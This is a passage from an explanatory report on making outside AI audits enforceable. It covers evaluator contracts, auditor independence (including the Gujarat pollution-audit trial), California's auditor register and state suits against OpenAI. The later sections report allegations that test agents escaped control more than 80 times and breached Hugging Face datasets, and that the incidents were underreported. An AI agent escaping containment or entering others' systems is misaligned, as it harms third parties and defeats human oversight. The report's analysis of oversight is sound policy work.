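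An evaluator that had hired staff because of the pledge could instead argue that it reasonably relied on the promise and lost money as a result. Courts sometimes enforce promises on those grounds. OpenAI would answer that a sensible organization waits for a signed agreement, and that "employee-like" is too vague to enforce. Even if the claim succeeded, the evaluator might recover only the money it had spent.

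The signed agreements, including the unpaid one, are much more likely to be binding because both sides take on obligations. But normally only the parties can sue. A customer or a company like Hugging Face has no claim under Transluce's contract just because a better assessment would have protected it. Outsiders would need a different legal basis, such as a law against deceiving the public.

Transluce itself would first have to prove that OpenAI breached their contract. The terms let OpenAI decide whether to grant further access, so OpenAI would often be within its rights to refuse. Most American courts require a party with this kind of discretion to use it in good faith, which might help Transluce if OpenAI rejected every request for no reason. Apollo could point to OpenAI's promise not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable, but would have to show why OpenAI withheld it.

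If a developer breaks its contract with an evaluator, contract law generally compensates the evaluator only for its own loss, not for the public's far larger one. An unpaid evaluator cannot claim a lost fee. Suppose it sends four people for six weeks at a cost of $5,000 per person per week (invented figures). If the breach made the work useless, the evaluator might recover its $120,000, which a developer with revenue of $47 billion a year takes in every 80 seconds or so. A paid evaluator could recover even less, because a developer that pays the full fee but withholds the evidence has caused it almost no financial loss.

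A judge could instead order the developer to provide the access. Courts sometimes do this when money is a poor substitute, as it is here. But they are reluctant to supervise a long, complicated collaboration, and the time set aside for a six-week assessment could easily run out before the first serious hearing. The evaluator would also be suing a company whose cooperation it needs for future work.

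These contracts are likely to control evaluators more effectively than developers, because the developer is in a much better position to enforce them. A leaked training method could be worth a great deal of money, and courts regularly order people to keep trade secrets confidential.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 let an evaluator disclose confidential information when the law or a court order requires it, provided the evaluator tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. If the November agreements contain the same exception, a regulator with a subpoena could obtain findings that the evaluator is not allowed to publish.

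### Designs for a stronger contract

Better drafting could solve some of these problems. A contract could set fixed damages, require money in escrow, name a beneficiary and provide for binding arbitration. These are only proposals, and none appears in the terms Transluce has published.

With fixed damages, the parties agree in advance what a breach will cost, so the evaluator does not have to prove its loss. Suppose a developer must pay $1 million for each week that it withholds promised evidence, up to six weeks. In the invented example from the first section, a damaging finding costs the developer $200 million. A developer that considers only the money will hand over the evidence if it thinks the chance of such a finding is below 3%, and otherwise pay the $6 million. The clause would push slow or overcautious managers to comply, but it would not stop a company from withholding evidence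 that it knows is damaging.

Raising the sum to $200 million would make it hard to enforce. Courts generally enforce fixed damages that reasonably estimate the harm from a breach and reject those meant as punishment. A judge would struggle to justify $200 million when the evaluator stood to lose $120,000. Basing the sum on the cost of hiring another group to redo the assessment would be safer, but the sum would be much smaller.

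In escrow, a neutral third party holds the developer's deposit from the start and returns it once the developer has provided the promised access. A small nonprofit then doesn't have to collect money from a very large company after a breach, though a court could still reject an excessive forfeit. The evaluator should not receive the forfeited deposit, because it would then profit from declaring a breach. The money could instead pay for a second assessment by another evaluator.

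A named beneficiary is an outsider with the right to enforce the contract. A state attorney general would be a good choice, since that office doesn't depend on the developer for future work. The beneficiary would still struggle to prove a financial loss, so the contract should let it demand the promised access rather than compensation. Developers will resist this design more than the others because it lets a public prosecutor enforce a private agreement.

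Arbitration is the best remedy for delay. Before the work starts, the parties could appoint an arbitrator who has technical knowledge and has signed a confidentiality agreement, and they could require a ruling within five days of a complaint. The arbitrator could look at the disputed material in private and decide whether the developer's reason for withholding it was genuine. American courts usually confirm arbitrators' decisions without rehearing the whole case. Since arbitration is often secret, the contract should also require a short public summary of each ruling.

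Requiring evaluators to publish a developer's refusals would build on rights that Transluce and Apollo already have. An evaluator that is only allowed to report refusals may keep quiet to protect its relationship with the developer, and a requirement would remove that choice. The evaluator would publish a list of its requests, with the date, the developer's answer and the reason given for each, leaving out confidential details. This would affect the developer very little unless it refused many requests.

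A developer could stay off the list without refusing a request, by calling it premature or saying that talks are continuing until the evaluators run out of time. The contract should treat any request without a clear answer after, say, five working days as a refusal. A rule like this would have helped in the argument between Meinke and Chen, because the public could have seen what Apollo asked for and how OpenAI answered.

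## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Under the Illinois Act, a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The White House Accord also lets companies choose their auditors. This gives auditors a reason to report favorably, because a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next year.

An auditor can be lenient without lying, for example by accepting management's explanation of a failed test, sampling the records that are easiest to get, or calling a serious deviation minor. Auditors who refuse may lose clients to more lenient ones, so leniency can spread even if most auditors start out honest.

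In the first section's invented example, accepting an audit had an expected cost of $25 million. Suppose the developer finds an auditor so lenient that the chance of a damaging finding drops from 10% to 1%. The expected cost falls to $7 million, so a guaranteed fine of $10 million for refusing is now enough to make the developer accept. The developer would then obey the law, but the public would learn very little from the audit. Raising the fine wouldn't help, because the developer would still choose the lenient auditor.

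Working for free removes only part of an auditor's conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a developer's cooperation to see its next model, which may discourage them from publishing damaging findings. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, but it needs OpenAI's consent for the second stage of its work.

Embedded assessors may also come to like the people they assess. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who have a desk at the company and join the staff for Friday drinks find it hard to criticize their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

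### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping samples.

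Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
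- A central pool, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of real measurements and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

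Late in the second year, the colleges also backchecked some plants audited under the old system. Auditors had reported 7% of soot and dust readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

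The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the plant had neither chosen nor paid them. The drop therefore did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty plants in that group account for part of this gap, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by only three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

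This pattern probably arose from how the regulator punished violations. It seldom took severe action against plants slightly over the limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. Plants cleaned up where an honest report would have exposed them to the most severe penalties.

### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat trial shows that the same auditors can report quite differently when the company they audit no longer chooses and pays them. This part of the result should also apply to AI auditors, since it depends on auditors' incentives and not on what they audit.

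The experiment doesn't show that a central pool would work by itself, because the researchers introduced several changes together and could not separate their effects. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could bribe an auditor whose work nobody rechecks, and an auditor whose work was rechecked would still gain from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose their auditors. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which is some evidence that this change mattered independently, but the researchers did not randomize it.

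Rechecking would be much harder in AI than for chimney emissions, where two competent teams with the same instruments should get similar readings and the law sets a numerical limit. Teams looking for deception in a model may use different tests and disagree about what counts as deception, and the developer may have changed the model between checks. Rechecks would work better for factual questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its safety framework.

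Random assignment also requires many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial. AI auditors specialize, Apollo in deception and other groups in biology, so a lottery might send a biologist to examine a monitoring system. A regulator could instead assign a lead auditor and let it hire specialists. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as it would at a frontier developer.

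Better incentives for auditors don't make companies accept audits. Under both the old and new systems, roughly 30% of the Gujarat plants filed no audit report in a given year, even though the official penalty was closure. Some of these plants had shut down or said the rule did not apply to them. The cleanup also depended on a regulator that punished the worst polluters. More honest audits of AI companies may not change the companies' behavior if nobody acts on the reports.

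### Audits of online platforms and of Facebook

The EU's Digital Services Act applies the usual arrangement to technology companies. Under Article 37, the largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result, and an auditor may not serve the same platform for more than ten years in a row. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't.

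Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and several contained negative conclusions on particular duties. So auditors paid by their clients are willing to report at least some bad news. But readers cannot tell from the reports how much the auditors missed, because the law does not require anyone to repeat a random sample of their work the way the colleges did in Gujarat.

A well-known failure involved the accounting firm PwC, which Facebook hired to assess its privacy program. A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required Facebook to get an outside assessment every two years. PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively from February 2015 to February 2017. In December 2015, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users through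 a quiz app. The public version of PwC's assessment, which is heavily redacted, contains no sign of this.

The FTC changed the rules in a 2019 settlement. The assessor now had to rely mainly on its own fact-gathering and testing, not on statements from Facebook's management, and the FTC could remove it. In 2023 the agency said that a new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. The audits seem to have improved, though the new order also set more requirements that Facebook could fail to meet. Facebook was still paying the assessor, which suggests that independent testing can help even when the client pays for it.

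AI auditors could easily repeat PwC's mistake. An auditor that checks whether a developer's monitoring system exists and has an owner may miss an incident the system failed to stop. The accord's test is whether controls are "operating as intended", which is close to the question PwC answered.

### California's register of auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state register of auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes. He also signed a companion law, SB 813, on how outside organizations can verify that AI systems comply with state law.

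The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) describes an April 2025 version of the bill. Under that version, from January 1, 2027, auditors would have had to enroll with the state, pay a fee and submit a description of their procedures for publication before carrying out any AI audit that California law required. Legislators amended the bill on its way to the governor, so earlier versions are only a guide to its details.

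That version barred an auditor from having any financial interest in a client except its fee. An auditor could not take a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, or audit a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months. It had to keep clients' information confidential unless the client agreed in writing or an exception applied, such as the one for official inquiries from state and federal regulators. That exception would be valuable in AI, where contracts often let the developer decide what an evaluator may disclose.

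The rules were weaker on punishment. They would have barred auditors from knowingly misrepresenting anything important in a report, and let members of the public report misconduct on a state website. The state would have kept those complaints until ten years after the auditor's enrollment ended and shared them with other agencies for enforcement. It apparently would not have published them, though it would have published what auditors wrote about themselves. The committee's summary mentions no fines and no procedure for removing an auditor from the register.

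AB 1405 also let clients choose their auditors and did not require anyone to have an audit (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). It applied only to audits required by California statutes, and the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires none. Under the 2025 definition, a San Francisco developer could hire an unregistered auditor for an audit required by Illinois law.

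The register may be expensive to run. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the state agency in charge expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees had to cover even $5 million and 50 auditors enrolled (a hypothetical number), each would pay $100,000 a year, which might keep small nonprofits away.

### Levels of assurance

A developer that hires a lenient auditor can still announce that it passed an audit. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state how deep the audit went, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are their own rough estimates from January 2026.

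| Level | Length | Typical access | What it can still miss | Estimated cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Training and testing logs, records of decisions, interviews across teams | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
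| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and relevant communications | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

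They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They would reserve AAL-4 for the highest stakes, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Even an AAL-2 audit assumes the company is not actively deceiving the auditors.

Stating an audit's level of assurance would make it harder to pass off a three-week test of one model as a review of the whole company. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is about as long as an AAL-2 audit and includes some of the same access, but its scope is too narrow to qualify. The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level of assurance.

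The scale does less to prevent auditors from being lenient within a level. Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the company to pay the auditor only at AAL-3, so a developer could pay its own auditor at AAL-1 and AAL-2, the two levels they expected to be feasible by now. The conflict of interest therefore remains as laws and the accord begin to require audits.

### Auditing the auditors, and other ways to pay them

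Finance has faced this problem for longer. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar nonprofit for AI that would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access, the closest AI equivalent to a Gujarat backcheck.

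Repeating a fraction of audits could be enough to deter leniency if the penalty is large. Suppose leniency earns an auditor an extra $1 million (all figures are invented), and inspectors repeat one audit in five and always notice leniency. To be deterred, the auditor must expect to lose more than $5 million if caught. A nonprofit could hardly pay such a fine, but losing its accreditation might cost it that much in future work. If inspectors noticed only half of the lenient audits they repeated, the loss would have to exceed $10 million.

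Limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client are harder to borrow from finance. Rules for financial auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. An AI auditor whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get almost 17% from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a higher limit may be necessary, or that auditors could also take other work. Many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that build them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs.

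Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry could pay for audits instead of the developer. A 0.1% levy on a developer with annual revenue of $47 billion would raise $47 million a year, enough for dozens of AAL-2 audits at the estimated minimum price. Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate reports, but mainly about losses they would have to cover. The paper recommends none of these options yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The strongest evidence is from Gujarat, and it supports combining a central fund with assigned auditors and random rechecks. A levy would achieve much less if developers could still choose which auditors received the money.

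### How many auditors there are

In January 2026, only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety testing of frontier AI, according to Brundage and colleagues. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, while CAISI had far less. The AI Evaluator Forum started in December 2025 with eight members, including METR, Transluce, the RAND research institute and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks. Not all eight are equipped to audit a whole company.

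Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most of the private groups. A donor has no product to protect, but it can change its priorities, so a nonprofit that relies on a few donors is only somewhat more secure than one that relies on a few clients.

Apollo's six-person team at OpenAI would have taken up 30% to 40% of Apollo's January staff. Even if Apollo has grown since, it could not provide teams of that size to all six signatories of the accord at once. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. By that standard, even the larger audit groups would struggle to audit a whole developer alone.

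Industry groups have cited the shortage to argue against mandatory audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, told California legislators that the field lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources. The Assembly committee replied that many AI audit firms already existed, largely because New York City had passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of hiring software. Demand for audits can evidently create a supply of auditors, but checking a hiring tool for racial bias is a much narrower job than finding out whether a model can evade its developer's control.

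Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors could cover most developers at the lower assurance levels if they brought in more people. Accounting firms and security testers could join teams led by AI specialists, and universities have many researchers with the right technical skills. Accreditation and training would take time, and a deadline that comes before they are complete could reward firms that do quick, shallow audits. Illinois developers have until 2028, but the accord's signatories are supposed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026.

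## Lawsuits, settlements and court orders

Facebook agreed to outside privacy assessments to settle a case with the FTC, although no audit law applied to it. A court could also require an AI developer to accept outside audits, or to stop training a model for a time, if a plaintiff first shows that the company broke an ordinary law, such as the ban on deceiving consumers. In 2026 several states and a group of nonprofits were seeking such orders.

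### From subpoena to contempt

State attorneys general can issue subpoenas, which are binding demands for evidence, before they decide whether to sue. In a letter of August 4, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and colleagues from other states accused OpenAI of failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and California served one at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

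If the attorney general sues, the state files a complaint that sets out the alleged facts, the laws it believes the company broke and the orders it wants. The company usually asks the judge to dismiss the case, and a ruling on that can take months. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, where each side must give the other relevant documents and let its employees answer questions under oath. California's rules also let a party inspect and test electronic records, so the state's experts could study OpenAI's monitoring logs long before a trial. If OpenAI refused, the state could ask a judge to overrule it, which Apollo and Transluce cannot do under their published terms. The public might learn little, because judges often let companies keep trade secrets under seal.

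A plaintiff that cannot wait for a trial can ask for an interim injunction. In federal court, it must generally show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and that fairness and the public interest favor the order. Elon Musk failed this test in March 2025, when a judge refused to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. ABC News' *Judge says Elon Musk's claims of harm from OpenAI are a 'stretch'* describes her doubts at a hearing the month before. California's courts make injunctions easier for the state to get. If an attorney general will probably win under a law that provides for injunctions, the courts presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the company. The company can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would gravely damage it, which a developer facing a long training pause could probably do.

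Most cases settle. Once a judge or agency approves the terms as a consent order, the order binds the company much as a ruling against it would.

| Stage | Rough time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Weeks to more than a year | California sued OpenAI about seven weeks after its subpoena |
| Interim injunction | Days in an emergency, otherwise weeks or months | Florida's motion against OpenAI was still pending after six weeks |
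| Settlement | Often one to two years | The FTC and Facebook settled 16 months after the agency confirmed its investigation |
| Trial and judgment | Two to four years after the complaint | California sued Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants in May 2016 and won in January 2020 |
| Appeals | One to three more years | Johnson & Johnson's appeals ended in February 2023 |
| Contempt | Months or years after the order | A judge found Apple in contempt 15 months after her injunction on its App Store took effect |

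Contempt is disobedience of a court order. A judge can fine the company until it obeys and can jail a person who could comply but refuses. The fines may be small. California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $6,000 for each intentional violation of an injunction, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A year of defiance would cost about $2.2 million, which a developer with annual revenue of $47 billion takes in about every 25 minutes.

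But a judge who loses patience can also tighten the order itself. In 2025 the judge in the Apple case immediately barred the company from charging commissions on purchases made outside its apps, and referred the matter to prosecutors. A developer that ignored an order to admit an assessor would risk a similar reaction, perhaps a ban on releasing the model.

### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. In his press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), he accused OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, both much older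 than the AI industry, but not SB 53, the state's frontier AI law.

California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight while removing safeguards from the models it was testing and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. To win on the deception claim, a public prosecutor has to show only that the statements were likely to mislead people, not that any particular customer relied on them.

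OpenAI could reply that paying customers do not choose a chatbot for how the company tests an unreleased research model, and that its assurances were too general to be false. The state's other theory, that OpenAI let its agents enter other people's systems without permission, raises a newer problem because laws against hacking usually punish someone who breaks in knowingly, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI intended the July breach.

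A public nuisance, such as pollution, interferes with the rights of a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. This claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI promised, so it would also work against a developer that never discussed safety in public.

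According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the July breach "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these incidents itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been harmless.

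The number is therefore an alleged admission, and most of the rest is accusation. California says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

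OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own models. That may be a good reason to investigate them too, but it is not much of a defense, since similar conduct by other companies doesn't excuse OpenAI's.

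California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of two defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the judge counted misleading marketing materials individually, and the penalty was about $302 million even after an appeal reduced it. If the court counted one violation for each of a million misled users (an invented number), OpenAI's two entities would owe $5 billion.

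The profits may be hard to identify, because the internal model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never for sale. The state could perhaps argue that OpenAI saved money by not monitoring its experiments properly.

An injunction would probably matter more than the money. The requests that IBTimes UK and Xinhua list include neither an outside auditor nor a training pause, but a judge could impose either one to end the nuisance, or the two sides could agree to either in a settlement. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported in late November that Bonta had defended the suit in his newsletter, but it mentioned no new filing.

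Bonta sued, but California depends so heavily on the AI industry that it may prefer a settlement with monitoring to an order that stops training. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus.

### Suits that ask for a pause

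Florida has asked for something much closer to a court-ordered pause. It sued five OpenAI entities and Altman on June 1, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state makes ten claims and seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which could influence a chief executive more than a fine the company pays.

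On September 28 Florida asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent third-party "guardrails and approval" while the case continues (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*, 2026). Such an order would combine a pause with an outside evaluation, because training could restart only with an outsider's approval. The reported wording doesn't identify the outsider or the standard for approval, so the judge would have to decide both.

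The motion relies heavily on warnings from OpenAI's own people. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, the motion quotes Altman telling the UN Security Council that OpenAI "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people can control them. OpenAI answered that it had already paused training of its most capable models and wanted rules for the whole industry. A voluntary pause can weaken the case for an urgent order, because a judge may see no immediate danger. But courts are wary of this argument, since a company can resume training whenever it likes.

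Geography may be a bigger obstacle for Florida. Tom's Hardware points out that the injunction provision Florida cites takes effect "throughout the state", so an order might not cover work done elsewhere. A ban on developing models in Florida would have little effect on OpenAI. A California court, by contrast, can give orders to a company headquartered in the state.

Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want a court order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models share human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. There is no accepted way to prove that, so the order would amount to a ban of unknown length. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, according to the same article.

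On November 12, four nonprofits went further and sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns the AI business founded as xAI (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices the nonprofits call unlawful include developing superintelligence and building AI systems that improve themselves. An order against all five companies would stop the main American rivals together, which would answer OpenAI's objection that the states are singling it out.

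The nonprofits have a harder case than Bonta because private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. They may meet this requirement, since in 2023 the California Supreme Court let an organization count staff time diverted to fighting a practice as such a loss. They would then have to persuade a judge that developing a more capable model is an unfair business practice in itself.

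### When a safety promise becomes enforceable

Altman's pledge of employee-like access is probably not a contract, but a company can be liable for a misleading promise even without one. This liability can arise under state laws like California's or under Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects the consumer's choice, even if the company did not intend to mislead anyone.

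Liability depends partly on whether the company was describing its current practices or making a promise. "We test our models in isolated environments" is false if the environments have a known route to the internet. A promise such as "We will give evaluators employee-like access" becomes deceptive mainly if the company never meant to keep it, or keeps advertising it after dropping it. Vague assurances, such as a commitment to safety, seldom lead to liability because courts assume that reasonable people don't rely on them.

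Investors have stronger rights when a company sells shares to the public. If its registration statement, the document it files before the sale, contains an important falsehood or misleading omission, buyers who lose money can sue without proving that the company lied on purpose. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement on November 10, according to the Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint. A false claim in that statement about how Anthropic tests its models could cost the company far more than the same claim in a blog post.

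Companies can also be sued over statements on their websites. After hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, sued over a description of its security practices that SolarWinds had posted for customers. In 2024 a judge let the claims about that description go ahead and dismissed most of the others. The SEC dropped the suit in November 2025, so the court never decided whether SolarWinds had defrauded anyone. But the ruling suggests that a detailed public safety document can expose a company to claims from investors, even if it was not written for them.

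As a side effect, companies may promise less. A lawyer reading California's complaint would advise a developer to replace "constant oversight" with "a range of monitoring measures", which is nearly impossible to prove false. Outsiders would then lose a standard for judging the company. The same lawyer might also worry about candor, because Florida and the nonprofits both use executives' warnings as evidence. The figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI's own count, so a developer that never looked for such incidents would have had no number to give.

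Some pressures discourage vagueness. Large customers ask for specific assurances, state laws require published safety frameworks, and investors can sue over omissions as well as false statements. Nuisance and unfairness claims can be brought even if the developer made no promise. The risk of vagueness is probably greatest for commitments the law doesn't require, such as a promise to let in outside auditors or to pause.

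### Outside assessors under a consent order

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can seek fines for later statements that violate a settlement order. Facebook's 20-year consent order, issued in 2012, introduced the outside assessments and banned the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices. In 2019, Facebook paid $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, after the FTC concluded that it had broken the order. A single violation of an FTC order can cost a company roughly $53,000, and each day of a continuing failure to comply counts as a separate violation.

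The 2019 settlement imposed a new 20-year order with stricter duties. Facebook must review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and report incidents that affect 500 or more users. An independent committee of the board oversees privacy, and the FTC approves the assessor. Mark Zuckerberg must certify compliance every quarter and can face personal penalties for a false certification.

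In 2023, after the assessor found gaps in the program, the FTC proposed going further. Meta, formerly Facebook, would have had to stop launching new products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the program had no material gaps. Meta went to court to block the change. A consent order with an AI developer could likewise halt new training runs or releases until an outside assessor approved the company's monitoring. A developer would accept this only if it feared something worse at trial, such as a larger penalty or a broader ban.

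The FTC can cancel a consent order before it expires. In December 2025 it canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool, citing the Trump administration's AI policy. An assessor with a 20-year mandate could therefore lose it after an election.

On September 30, 2026, an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The FTC normally keeps such investigations confidential until it sues or settles, so outsiders can't tell whether this one is close to a result. It could lead to an order like Facebook's or end without any action.

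Attorneys general can sometimes get concessions without suing when a company needs something from them. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, notes that OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company was tied to an agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta. He could have challenged the conversion in court, so OpenAI had a reason to negotiate. In the present suit, he has to create that pressure by showing he can win.

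### What could defeat these cases

The main difficulty is that the worst harms have not happened. At Hugging Face, the agents reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua, a serious breach but far from a catastrophe. A judge can order better containment based on that breach and similar incidents. To stop the training of a future model, a plaintiff would need evidence that this particular model is likely to cause grave harm, and an executive's speech about the risks of AI in general doesn't prove that. However, a practice can be unfair under Section 5 if it is "likely to cause" substantial injury, so the FTC doesn't have to wait for a disaster.

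Few judges know how to contain an AI agent, which makes it hard to write a good order. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a "reasonable" data security program. The court held that the order was too vague to enforce because a judge in a contempt case could not determine what it required. An order to develop AI "safely" would have the same flaw. An order to disconnect a particular test network from the internet would be enforceable, but it could be out of date within months.

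Courts can get around this by appointing experts. When Microsoft settled its antitrust case with the US government, the 2002 judgment set up a committee of three software specialists who could interview any employee and read Microsoft's source code, at the company's expense. They had better access than OpenAI has given anyone under the November agreements, and they kept it until 2011. But the committee's findings could not serve as evidence against Microsoft in court, and an AI developer would surely ask for the same concession.

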